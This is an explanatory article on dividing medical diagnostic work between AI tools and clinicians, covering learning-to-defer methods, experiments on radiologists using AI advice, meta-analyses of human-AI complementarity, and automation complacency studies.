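The loss falls when the network raises the output for the true label. In cases that the professional got right, it also falls when the network raises the output for "defer". Suppose that, for a certain kind of mammogram, the more likely label is correct 80% of the time and the radiologist is right 92% of the time. The loss is lowest when the outputs are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.92 divided by their sum, 1.92. This gives about 0.42 for the more likely label, 0.10 for the other label and 0.48 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest output, so the case goes to the radiologist, as the optimal rule requires.

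A simpler method is to train the model as usual, estimate separately how often the professional is right, and compare that with how likely the model is to be right. In theory this also leads to the optimal rule, but Mozannar and Sontag show that it can fail when the model is limited. In their example, the professional classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. Training the model on all the cases produces a compromise that suits neither group. Joint training fits the line to the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the professional. However, the resulting model may be poor at the cases it was never meant to decide, so a hospital could not fall back on it when the professional is away.

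### A split of 1,000 cases

Suppose a service has 1,000 cases, of which 700 are easy and 300 are hard for the model. The figures are invented.

| Who decides | Errors on 700 easy cases | Errors on 300 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 14 (2%) | 60 (20%) | 74 |
| Professional alone | 35 (5%) | 24 (8%) | 59 |
| Model takes easy cases, professional takes hard ones | 14 | 24 | 38 |

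The split results in 21 fewer errors than having the professional read all 1,000 cases, and the professional reads only 300. Compared with using the model alone, it prevents 36 errors and requires 300 human readings, which is 0.12 errors prevented per reading. Deferring the hard cases to the professional is therefore worthwhile if a reading costs less than 12% of what an error costs.

These gains depend on estimating the professional's error rate well enough to tell whether it is above or below the model's. If the professional's time is not counted, any estimate below 20% for the hard cases, such as 15%, leads to the right allocation. But if the developers measured human error on trainees and arrived at 25% for the hard cases, the system would leave those cases to the model. The service would then make 74 errors, 15 more than without the tool. If they instead measured specialists working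 on the easy cases without time pressure and arrived at 1%, the system would send every case to the professional, and the service would make 59 errors and save no time.

### Tests on medical images

Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), an early medical example of a system that learns when to rely on an existing diagnostic model and when to defer to clinicians. It learns from the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case, without needing the images, so developers can add it to a diagnostic tool without retraining the tool.

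On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and would have reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers also tested it with five commercial tools for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. With three of them, false positives fell by 5% to 15% compared with the tool alone or the clinicians alone, again without more missed cases. The other two did not show this improvement, which suggests that a hospital can't assume a deferral system will improve whatever tool it has.

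The workload figure comes from medical settings that Google DeepMind calls "hypothetical". The radiologists' opinions came from existing screening records, so nobody had to read a list with the clearer cases removed or act on CoDoC's allocation.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) added a third option. Its rejector can let the model decide, send the case to an unaided radiologist, or send it to a radiologist who also sees the model's output. The researchers trained it on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance, using the 14 conditions for which the model also gave an answer. They repeated the test on two larger sets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, where radiologists had read the images but the researchers had to simulate both the model's answers and the effect of its guidance.

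| Accuracy | Collab-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologist with guidance | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Best deferral system, two options | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Best deferral system, three options | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, ordinary deferral gained nothing, while the three-option system cut the error rate from 7.7% to 2.5% and sent about 38% of cases to a person. There are two reasons to be careful with this large gain. The data did not contain enough readings by each radiologist, so Sun and colleagues pooled them into a single imaginary reader, which removes the individual strengths and weaknesses that deferral is supposed to exploit. Also, as with the mammograms, most conditions are absent, so accuracy can be high even when a system misses many of the conditions that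 are present.

A rejector that received only the name of the condition, and nothing about the image or the model's answer, also reached the best score of 97.5%. It cannot pick out difficult X-rays. It can only assign each of the 14 conditions to one of the three options, for instance fractures to the radiologist with guidance, which a department could do with a written list. If the result holds up on more data, it would be very useful, but little of the benefit would come from judging cases one by one. The mathematics of surrogate losses did not help either, as a simple network trained to predict who would be correct beat one that used a formal deferral loss. Consistency is guaranteed only with unlimited data, and there were only 324 images here.

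### A professional whose accuracy changes

The rejectors described so far are based on the assumption that a professional's reliability stays constant through the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In their version of the optimal rule, the professional's chance of being right depends on the time as well as the case. They tried two ways of estimating it. One gives each time step its own rule for deferring, and the other uses a network that tracks whether the professional's recent answers were correct.

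For the medical test, Mou and colleagues used CheXpert, which has 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, and simulated a radiologist who tires during each day and recovers less as the week goes on. They based the shape of the decline on a study of radiology residents. They compared their method with a standard deferral system that had a separate version for each weekday but no information about the time of day. Taking account of time raised the system's average AUC from 0.792 to 0.837 with a general radiology workload, and from 0.774 to 0.807 with an emergency one. However, they had exaggerated the decline to make differences between methods visible, so the gains show that the method can track a radiologist's fatigue but can't be used to estimate how much a real department would benefit.

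They also ran a test using the recorded answers of three annotators who had labelled small photographs of animals and vehicles, and whose accuracy had varied during their sessions. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. In a simulated version of this test, withholding all feedback on the annotators' recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over time, and a department might get that benefit from a sensible timetable. Feedback was more useful when an annotator departed from the usual pattern.

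A working system would get such feedback only on the cases it defers. If it stops sending a radiologist a certain kind of case, it also stops learning how well she reads them, and may not detect that her performance has recovered after a break. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring some cases just to collect this information. They also warn that a system which takes over more cases when the professional tires reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the model is wrong. Another risk they raise is that managers could use the records to monitor individual staff.

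### Does AI advice help on the cases people keep?

The arrangement itself may also change how people work. They may put in less effort when a machine has already given a confident answer, or change their expectations when they know that only doubtful cases reach them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method that accounts for these responses and tests it in an online fact-checking experiment.

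The participants, members of the public, judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned more money for accurate answers. The AI was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, but the researchers used it like a narrow tool. It supplied only a probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. The researchers used their answers to estimate a curve, *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the displayed probability is *x*. If the AI decided alone, its accuracy would be *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide the cases where its accuracy would be higher than *V*(*x*), and people should decide the rest.

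When the AI gave a probability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to just follow it. The best policy was to automate these cases and give people the statements in between, about 45% of the total, along with the AI's probability.

Agarwal and colleagues call *V* a *sufficient statistic* because it contains everything a designer needs to know about the people involved, provided that their accuracy depends only on the probability they see and not on how the rest of the system works. If that holds, data from one design is enough to predict the results of all the others. In the second stage they checked this on new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five designs.

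| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything, with advice | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with advice in three coarse levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

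The AI alone scored 73.3%, so dividing the cases beat both full automation and human review of every case, though by modest margins. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its advice on the rest added only 0.2 points, which was within the range of chance. The advice added little because the remaining cases were the ones the AI was uncertain about, and a probability of 55% barely helps someone who is about to look the matter up. Where the AI did have useful information, automation had already used it more fully than people would have. When people had to decide every case, advice added much more, 3.4 points.

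This finding is compatible with the chest X-ray study, in which the option of giving advice accounted for the whole gain on real readings. That system could send a radiologist advice on conditions where the model was informative, whereas the fact-checking system had already removed such cases.

People did worse than the AI on cases where its confidence was high, mainly because they trusted their own information too much, whereas an earlier experiment found that radiologists gave too little weight to the tool. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave a 50% chance, but the researchers estimate that reduced effort did little harm to overall accuracy.

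Agarwal and colleagues then used the same curve to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. The best division would still give people 13.9% of cases, but would improve on full automation by only 0.4 percentage points. If people made every decision with the model's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Nobody tested these estimates with participants. Sol's true accuracy may be higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked by hand involved a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

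A hospital should not use these percentages, because the participants had no training and the facts were ones anyone could look up. A radiologist's curve would probably be much higher in the middle, which would widen the range of cases worth giving to a person. A hospital could measure that curve from cases its own radiologists have read while seeing the tool's score, but it would have to measure it again if the radiologists changed how they work.

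### The argument for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for a similar division in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. For years the standard view was that a radiologist and an AI tool should examine the same images together. Rajpurkar told Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that this arrangement often underperforms because radiologists tend to rely on the tool either too much or too little. He would rather make each responsible for different parts of the work. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes the version closest to deferral, *case allocation*, in which the AI handles some examinations, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is.

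The worked example shows why dividing the cases could be better than having a person check everything. The model makes 14 errors on the 700 easy cases, so a professional who reviewed all 700 could correct at most 14. If she also wrongly reversed one in 40 of the model's 686 correct answers, she would add 17 errors, leaving more than if nobody had reviewed the cases. Whether to separate the roles therefore depends on how often reviewers correct the model's wrong answers and how often they reverse its right ones. For most narrow tools, nobody has published both rates for the cases a service would want to automate.

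Some services already divide the work. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, the tool's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a woman's mammogram. Vara's certified software goes further and reports normal mammograms on its own. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, Rajpurkar himself calls for new models of oversight, such as independent certification bodies, before radiology adopts the idea widely. He says of AI systems that could do the routine work of a senior resident, "We're not there yet". He also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, whose products would benefit from wider adoption.

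Curtis Langlotz, interviewed for the same Orenstein article, still believes that humans and AI together are better than either alone. He takes contrary results as a sign that clinicians need training to use the tools. Yet he accepts that AI might work best without oversight on screening examinations that are almost certainly normal. He and Rajpurkar therefore disagree mostly about the less obvious cases, and about whether training can correct the biases that Rajpurkar wants to design around. Nina Kottler adds that patients do not want AI systems to provide their care autonomously, an objection that better accuracy would not necessarily answer.

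### What a strict division loses

When a case goes to either the model or the professional, nobody combines the information that each has. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this loss with a task that has four equally likely answers. The model receives one fact, such as a summary of the patient's vital signs, which narrows the answers to two. The doctor learns another fact from talking to the patient, which narrows them to a different two. Whichever of them gets the case must guess between two answers, so no deferral rule can be right more than half the time, although someone with both facts would be right every time.

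One proposed alternative is *learning to ask*, in which the system decides when to request information from the professional and a second model then makes the prediction from everything available. If the professional can answer only a limited number of requests, the best rule is to ask where the answer is expected to reduce error most. This recovers the lost information, but the professional now supplies data and the model makes the decision. If a patient might have sepsis, the doctor would enter that he has been confused since breakfast, and the software would decide whether he has it. Hospitals mean more than this by keeping a human in the loop, although a doctor could still decide on the treatment.

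The four-answer task was designed to be an extreme case. In the fact-checking experiment, a formula that combined people's answers with the AI's probabilities reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the best division, so pooling gained almost nothing. A strict division loses more when the professional and the model each have more information that the other lacks. It therefore looks more suitable for screening mammograms, where most of the evidence is in the image, than for a deteriorating patient on a ward. Even in screening, the rejector should have access to the woman's earlier images and her symptoms if the radiologist would have used them.

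The professional's remaining cases are also harder on average. In the worked example, she makes 24 errors on the hard cases if her error rate stays at 8% when she sees nothing else. If seeing only hard cases raised the rate to 15%, she would make 45 errors, the total would be 59, and the split would be no more accurate than the professional working alone. The split also saves less time when the remaining cases are harder. If a hard case takes twice as long as an easy one, the 300 hard cases are 30% of the caseload but 46% of the work.

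There is little evidence on whether accuracy suffers in this way. Mou and colleagues note that the effects of fatigue may depend on how difficult the cases are, but their simulation of a radiologist left this out. In the fact-checking experiment, people who received only the doubtful statements, without advice, did about as well as predicted, which is somewhat reassuring. But they judged only eight such statements in a row, while a radiologist would face a list of doubtful cases every working day.

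The medical studies cannot settle the question because they reused readings from ordinary work or research, or simulated the reader. The problem is not limited to deferral: *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* finds that most studies in the field evaluate algorithms in isolation rather than as part of radiologists' work. A proper test would randomly assign examinations to deferral or the usual reading, run for months, and follow up patients the model cleared as carefully as those whose examinations a radiologist read.

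## Do professional and tool together do better than either alone?

In most services, a professional sees the tool's output on every case and makes the decision. The usual evidence for this arrangement is a study showing that professionals do better with the tool than without it. That comparison leaves out the tool working alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 75% of cancers unaided and 82% with a tool that would find 88% by itself, all with the same number of false alarms. The tool working alone would find six more cancers in every hundred than the radiologist does with its help.

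*Complementarity* is a stricter standard that requires the professional and the tool together to outperform the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, accept that comparing the pair with the professional alone is sometimes right, for instance when the law rules out full automation. If a doctor must make the decision, a hospital only needs to know whether the tool improves the doctor's decisions. But anyone who says that a human check makes the tool more accurate needs evidence that the pair is more accurate than the tool alone.

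Medical reviews often don't compare a professional using a tool with the tool alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of clinicians reading scans with and without AI. Sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it, although the review describes the overall difference in accuracy as not statistically significant. Those figures don't show how well the tools would have done alone. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* claims that collaboration can outperform either party, but the first example in its table of evidence lists faster reporting and improved sensitivity, and both could occur even if the AI alone did better still.

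### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 results. To combine measures as different as accuracy and error, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

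Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of them come from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

| Average difference, *g* (95% confidence interval) | 2024, mostly non-generative AI | 2026, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
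| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, people performed better on average with AI than without it, but the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. Part of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. That makes the benchmark slightly too high, especially in small experiments. Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular tool will perform in a particular clinic.

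The type of task accounted for some of that variation. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on *decision tasks*, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They did better on *creation tasks*, such as writing a text or making an image (*g* = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Narrow tools almost always support decision tasks, so the negative result is the relevant one for them.

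Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell well short of the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

The 2026 update qualifies this a little. Explanations were associated with larger improvements over unaided people, and dividing the work into sub-tasks was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The update excludes simple predictive models, so it is better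 evidence that the problem persists with chatbots than it is about tools that read mammograms.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Many of the participants in these experiments were students or online workers. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, draft dated August 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists with a narrow tool. They assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The tool was trained on the CheXpert X-rays and gave a probability for each finding on a list. It used only the image, whereas a radiologist normally also has the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

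The researchers tested four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's history, and all three together. In the largest part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. This design cannot show how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changes when the AI's prediction is added, so 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart to give them time to forget. Another 35 radiologists read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

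For each finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the opinions of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, and counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The tool's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have come closer to the specialists' verdict by copying its predictions. Yet seeing them did not significantly improve the radiologists' average performance. Seeing the clinical history did, reducing the average distance between their probabilities and that verdict by 4%.

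The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account. Seeing them narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the tool's by 18% and added about 4% to the time spent on each patient. Average performance stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there.

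The benefit of the clinical history may be overstated, because the five specialists had seen it too. A radiologist with the same history might agree with them more often without being closer to the truth, and most of these findings have no definitive test. However, the results held when the researchers built the standard in other ways, including from the other participants' readings. Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the results. The experiment could not show whether the radiologists would have learned to use the tool better over months of working with it.

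### Two mistakes in combining evidence

People who weigh evidence correctly should not do worse, on average, when they have more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how the radiologists updated their estimates. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as separate from what they had already seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

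The odds calculation used earlier for sepsis flags can show both mistakes. Suppose a radiologist has looked at an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The tool then gives a score that, across all patients, multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 9. The researchers' model of her new estimate is

odds after = (AI's multiplier)^*b* × (her own odds)^*d*

If the evidence is separate, *b* and *d* should both be 1. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. With those weights, her estimate rises from 20% to 34%. Whether that is too low or too high depends on how much the score adds to what she already knew. The correct multipliers below are invented.

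| What the score adds | Correct multiplier | Correct estimate | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence she had not seen | 9 | 69% | 34% |
| Nothing, because it reflects a shadow she has already taken into account | 1 | 20% | 34% |
| Mild reassurance, because a shadow like this would usually score higher if it were pneumonia | 1/3 | 8% | 34% |

In the first row she gives the AI too little weight. In the other two she counts the same shadow twice, and in the last she becomes more worried when she should have become less worried.

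Double counting could explain why middling AI scores made the radiologists worse. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although correct use of the score would have lowered them. Underweighting alone could not have caused the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but stops short changes her decision only when a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. Of the models the researchers compared, only the one with both mistakes reproduced the raised estimates.

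That model predicts the direction of the effects better than their size, and the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance. They did test a simpler explanation, that radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's, for fear of missing something. But the radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, which this explanation does not predict.

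Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the tool alone. Rajpurkar, one of the co-authors, has argued for this division of labour elsewhere.

### Which radiologists benefit?

On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. In 2024 Feiyang Yu and colleagues looked for predictors of improvement among 140 of the same radiologists, using all 15 findings for which the tool gave a probability. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, nor having used AI tools before predicted who benefited.

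Radiologists' accuracy without the tool also did not predict how much the tool helped them, which is more surprising because weaker readers have more room to improve. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and her improvement on another. Using the same patients for both would have made weaker readers seem to benefit more, because a radiologist who looks weak after an unlucky run of unaided cases will probably do better on her next set, with or without AI.

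The size of the tool's error on a given case mattered more than the radiologist's background. When the tool's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where the two differed by more than 80 points, the radiologists' error rose by about 17 points.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and added another trait, the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy. Across the 15 findings, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Radiologists with lower unaided accuracy gained more than others with similar confidence gaps. When accuracy was similar, radiologists with smaller confidence gaps gained more, by about half a percentage point for a typical difference between readers.

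This makes sense, because a radiologist who knows how often she errs can better judge when to take advice. But in a subset of 140 radiologists neither association was statistically significant, and the link with confidence also weakened under Martin's other measures. This evidence is too fragile for a department to use in choosing who gets the tool, though there is even less reason to choose by seniority.

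### When can a pair beat its better member?

A professional and a tool can do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes and the professional can tell whose answer to trust when they disagree. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) expresses the first condition as the correlation between their errors, and the second as *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

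For a yes-or-no question, the second condition has a simple form. Suppose the professional keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with it. The pair then beats its better member only if

share of disagreements she settles correctly > share of disagreements in which the better member is right

Two examples that Vaccaro and colleagues take from a single study show how demanding this can be. Participants saw an AI's prediction and then judged whether hotel reviews were fake, or classified pictures of birds. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. The last three rows are estimates that treat both tasks as yes-or-no questions and assume that people and the AI erred independently.

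| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Cases in which they disagree | 48% | 36% |
| Disagreements in which the better member is right | 69% | 61% |
| Disagreements settled correctly | 60% | 86% |

On the hotel reviews, people would have settled 69% of disagreements correctly by always deferring to the AI. They settled about 60% correctly, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people would have settled 61% correctly by always trusting themselves, and they easily did better than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when they are wrong. Losses are also more likely when the AI is stronger because it is harder to do better than always deferring to it. If a tool is right in nine disagreements out of ten, a professional has to settle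 more than 90% of them correctly to improve on its accuracy.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment faced much the same difficulty, because the tool was better than most of them. Combining their estimates with the tool's could also add only a little, because both were based on the same image. An ideal combination would have had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the tool alone.

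A formula can sometimes combine the professional's judgement with the tool's. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* averaged senior clinicians' confidence that a brain structure was missing with the AI's probability. The average was right 98.1% of the time, against 96.8% for the clinicians alone. The AI alone scored 97%, but that figure is an average across several datasets, so this is only weak evidence that the two do better together than either alone. With averaging, the clinician doesn't have to decide whether to rely on her own judgement or the AI's, but she also loses the final say.

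Better information about how reliable the tool is on each case may also help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated their correct answers from their errors. Participants were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own first answers when the AI's confidence was more informative. The 2024 meta-analysis found that displaying confidence made no difference on average, but the two findings may be compatible, since displaying confidence helps only if it is informative.

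*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when there are more than two possible answers, a professional and a tool can also succeed together by choosing one that neither had proposed. If a doctor suspects pneumonia and a tool suggests heart failure, the disagreement might prompt her to look for a blood clot in the lung. A box on an image or a percentage without an explanation gives her little help in finding such an alternative.

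### Can the same person trust a tool too little and too much?

Under-reliance can waste as much of a tool's value as over-reliance. One possible cause is *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when that is the wrong choice. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Agarwal and colleagues see something similar in their own results, but their radiologists do not seem to have disliked the tool. Only 16% of those surveyed thought it inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Evidently, people can give good advice too little weight even when they don't object to its source.

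In routine practice, how often professionals disagree with a tool varies widely between individuals and over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing a tool to detect blood clots in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of its flags and others almost none.

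The fall in the rejection rate could mean that radiologists overcame their aversion to the tool, but it could equally mean that they became complacent. Follow-up scans offer a partial check on cases where radiologists diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged. In 54% of the later scans, the radiologist and the tool agreed within 30 days that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have cleared some of the clots.

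The chest X-ray experiment gives better evidence that the two failures can occur together. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a radiologist's estimate would change if she treated the AI's score as separate evidence, and sorted the assessments by how that change compared with the correct one. They then measured how much closer to or further from the specialists' verdict the estimates were when the radiologists saw the AI's score.

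| Treating the score as separate evidence would move the estimate | Share of assessments | Actual effect of seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and no further than it should go | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| In the wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

The radiologists gained a great deal from the AI in a quarter of cases, though less than they could have, and lost a little in the rest. Weighted by their shares of cases, these effects almost exactly cancel, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average. The figures pool all the radiologists, so they do not prove that each one made both kinds of error. But one person easily could, as the pneumonia example shows. The radiologist there responded to the score in the same way each time, and her response was too weak for one patient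 and too strong for the other two.

Telling her to trust the tool more would therefore not solve the problem. If she gave the score its full weight, she would reach 69% for all three patients, which is right for the first but much further from the truth for the others. Telling her to trust it less would have the opposite effect. Changing the order of work might help more. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, tested different workflows for clinicians and AI. She needs to know how much of the tool's evidence she has already seen, which a probability on a screen does not show.

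## Why do trained professionals accept wrong advice, and how often?

Professionals accept wrong advice mainly because checking a tool that is usually right takes effort and rarely reveals an error. The measured rate depends heavily on what a study counts. In one experiment, pathologists abandoned a correct answer for the tool's wrong one in 7% of all assisted readings. In another, inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the tool was wrong. The second figure may include many mistakes that the radiologists would have made without a tool.

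### When is it worth checking?

A professional who looks for a tool's mistakes has to spend time on every case, including the ones it got right. Checking is worthwhile if

chance the tool is wrong × harm the check would avert > cost of checking

A check prevents less harm on average if it might miss the error. The same reasoning explains why nurses stop answering alerts that are rarely useful.

Suppose a full check of a scan takes four minutes and the tool makes 20 errors per 1,000 scans. Checking all the scans takes 67 hours, or 3.3 hours per error if the radiologist spots every one. If the tool makes only 10 errors, finding each one takes 6.7 hours. When the errors are missed cancers, the time is probably well spent in both cases. But the radiologist has to spend it now, while the benefit goes to a few patients who may never know about it, and almost all her checks find nothing. Under time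 pressure, each check also takes four minutes away from another patient's scan.

A better tool therefore weakens the reason to check it, which can cancel much of the improvement. The figures below are invented.

| Per 1,000 cases | Tool's errors | Share the professional catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| New tool, same checking | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| New tool, less checking | 10 | 10% | 9 |

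The new tool makes half as many errors, but the number that reach patients falls only from 12 to 9. A hospital that expected its staff to check as carefully as before would have predicted 6. The professional now catches one error instead of eight, though she may be spending nearly as long on each case.

### Attention moves to where it seems needed

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a computer task modelled on flying. Volunteers without flying experience kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed fuel, and supervised an automatic system that was supposed to detect and correct engine malfunctions. When it failed to do so, the volunteer had to notice and step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

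The volunteers with the constant system detected about a third of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose system kept changing. Other volunteers, who only had to watch the gauges, caught nearly all the failures. So people could see the failures but missed them because they had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. A radiologist who supervises a tool while answering the phone and watching the queue grow is in a similar position.

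Neville Moray, who also studied how people supervise machines, later pointed out that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone who checks each gauge exactly as often as its reliability warrants will still miss some failures that occur between checks. To show complacency, researchers need to work out how often a person should have looked and measure how often they did, and few medical studies do either.

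Rare targets are harder to find, even for someone who is looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. A later study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect in breast screening. Radiologists missed about 30% of cancers that the researchers had slipped into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and about 12% of cancers in a test set where half the cases were cancers.

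Neither study involved an AI tool, but a good tool makes this problem worse, because cancers are even rarer among the scans it doesn't flag.

### The cockpit experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick separated the two kinds of error in a 1999 experiment. Students in a simulated flight task had to respond to events shown on gauges. Some also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The students knew the gauges were always right, so they could check the aid against them at any time.

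When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. The difference is a clean measure of omission errors because the second group shows how people respond when they have to watch for events themselves. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. This part of the experiment cannot show whether people would have resisted a human co-pilot any better, because the students without the aid never received a false instruction from any source.

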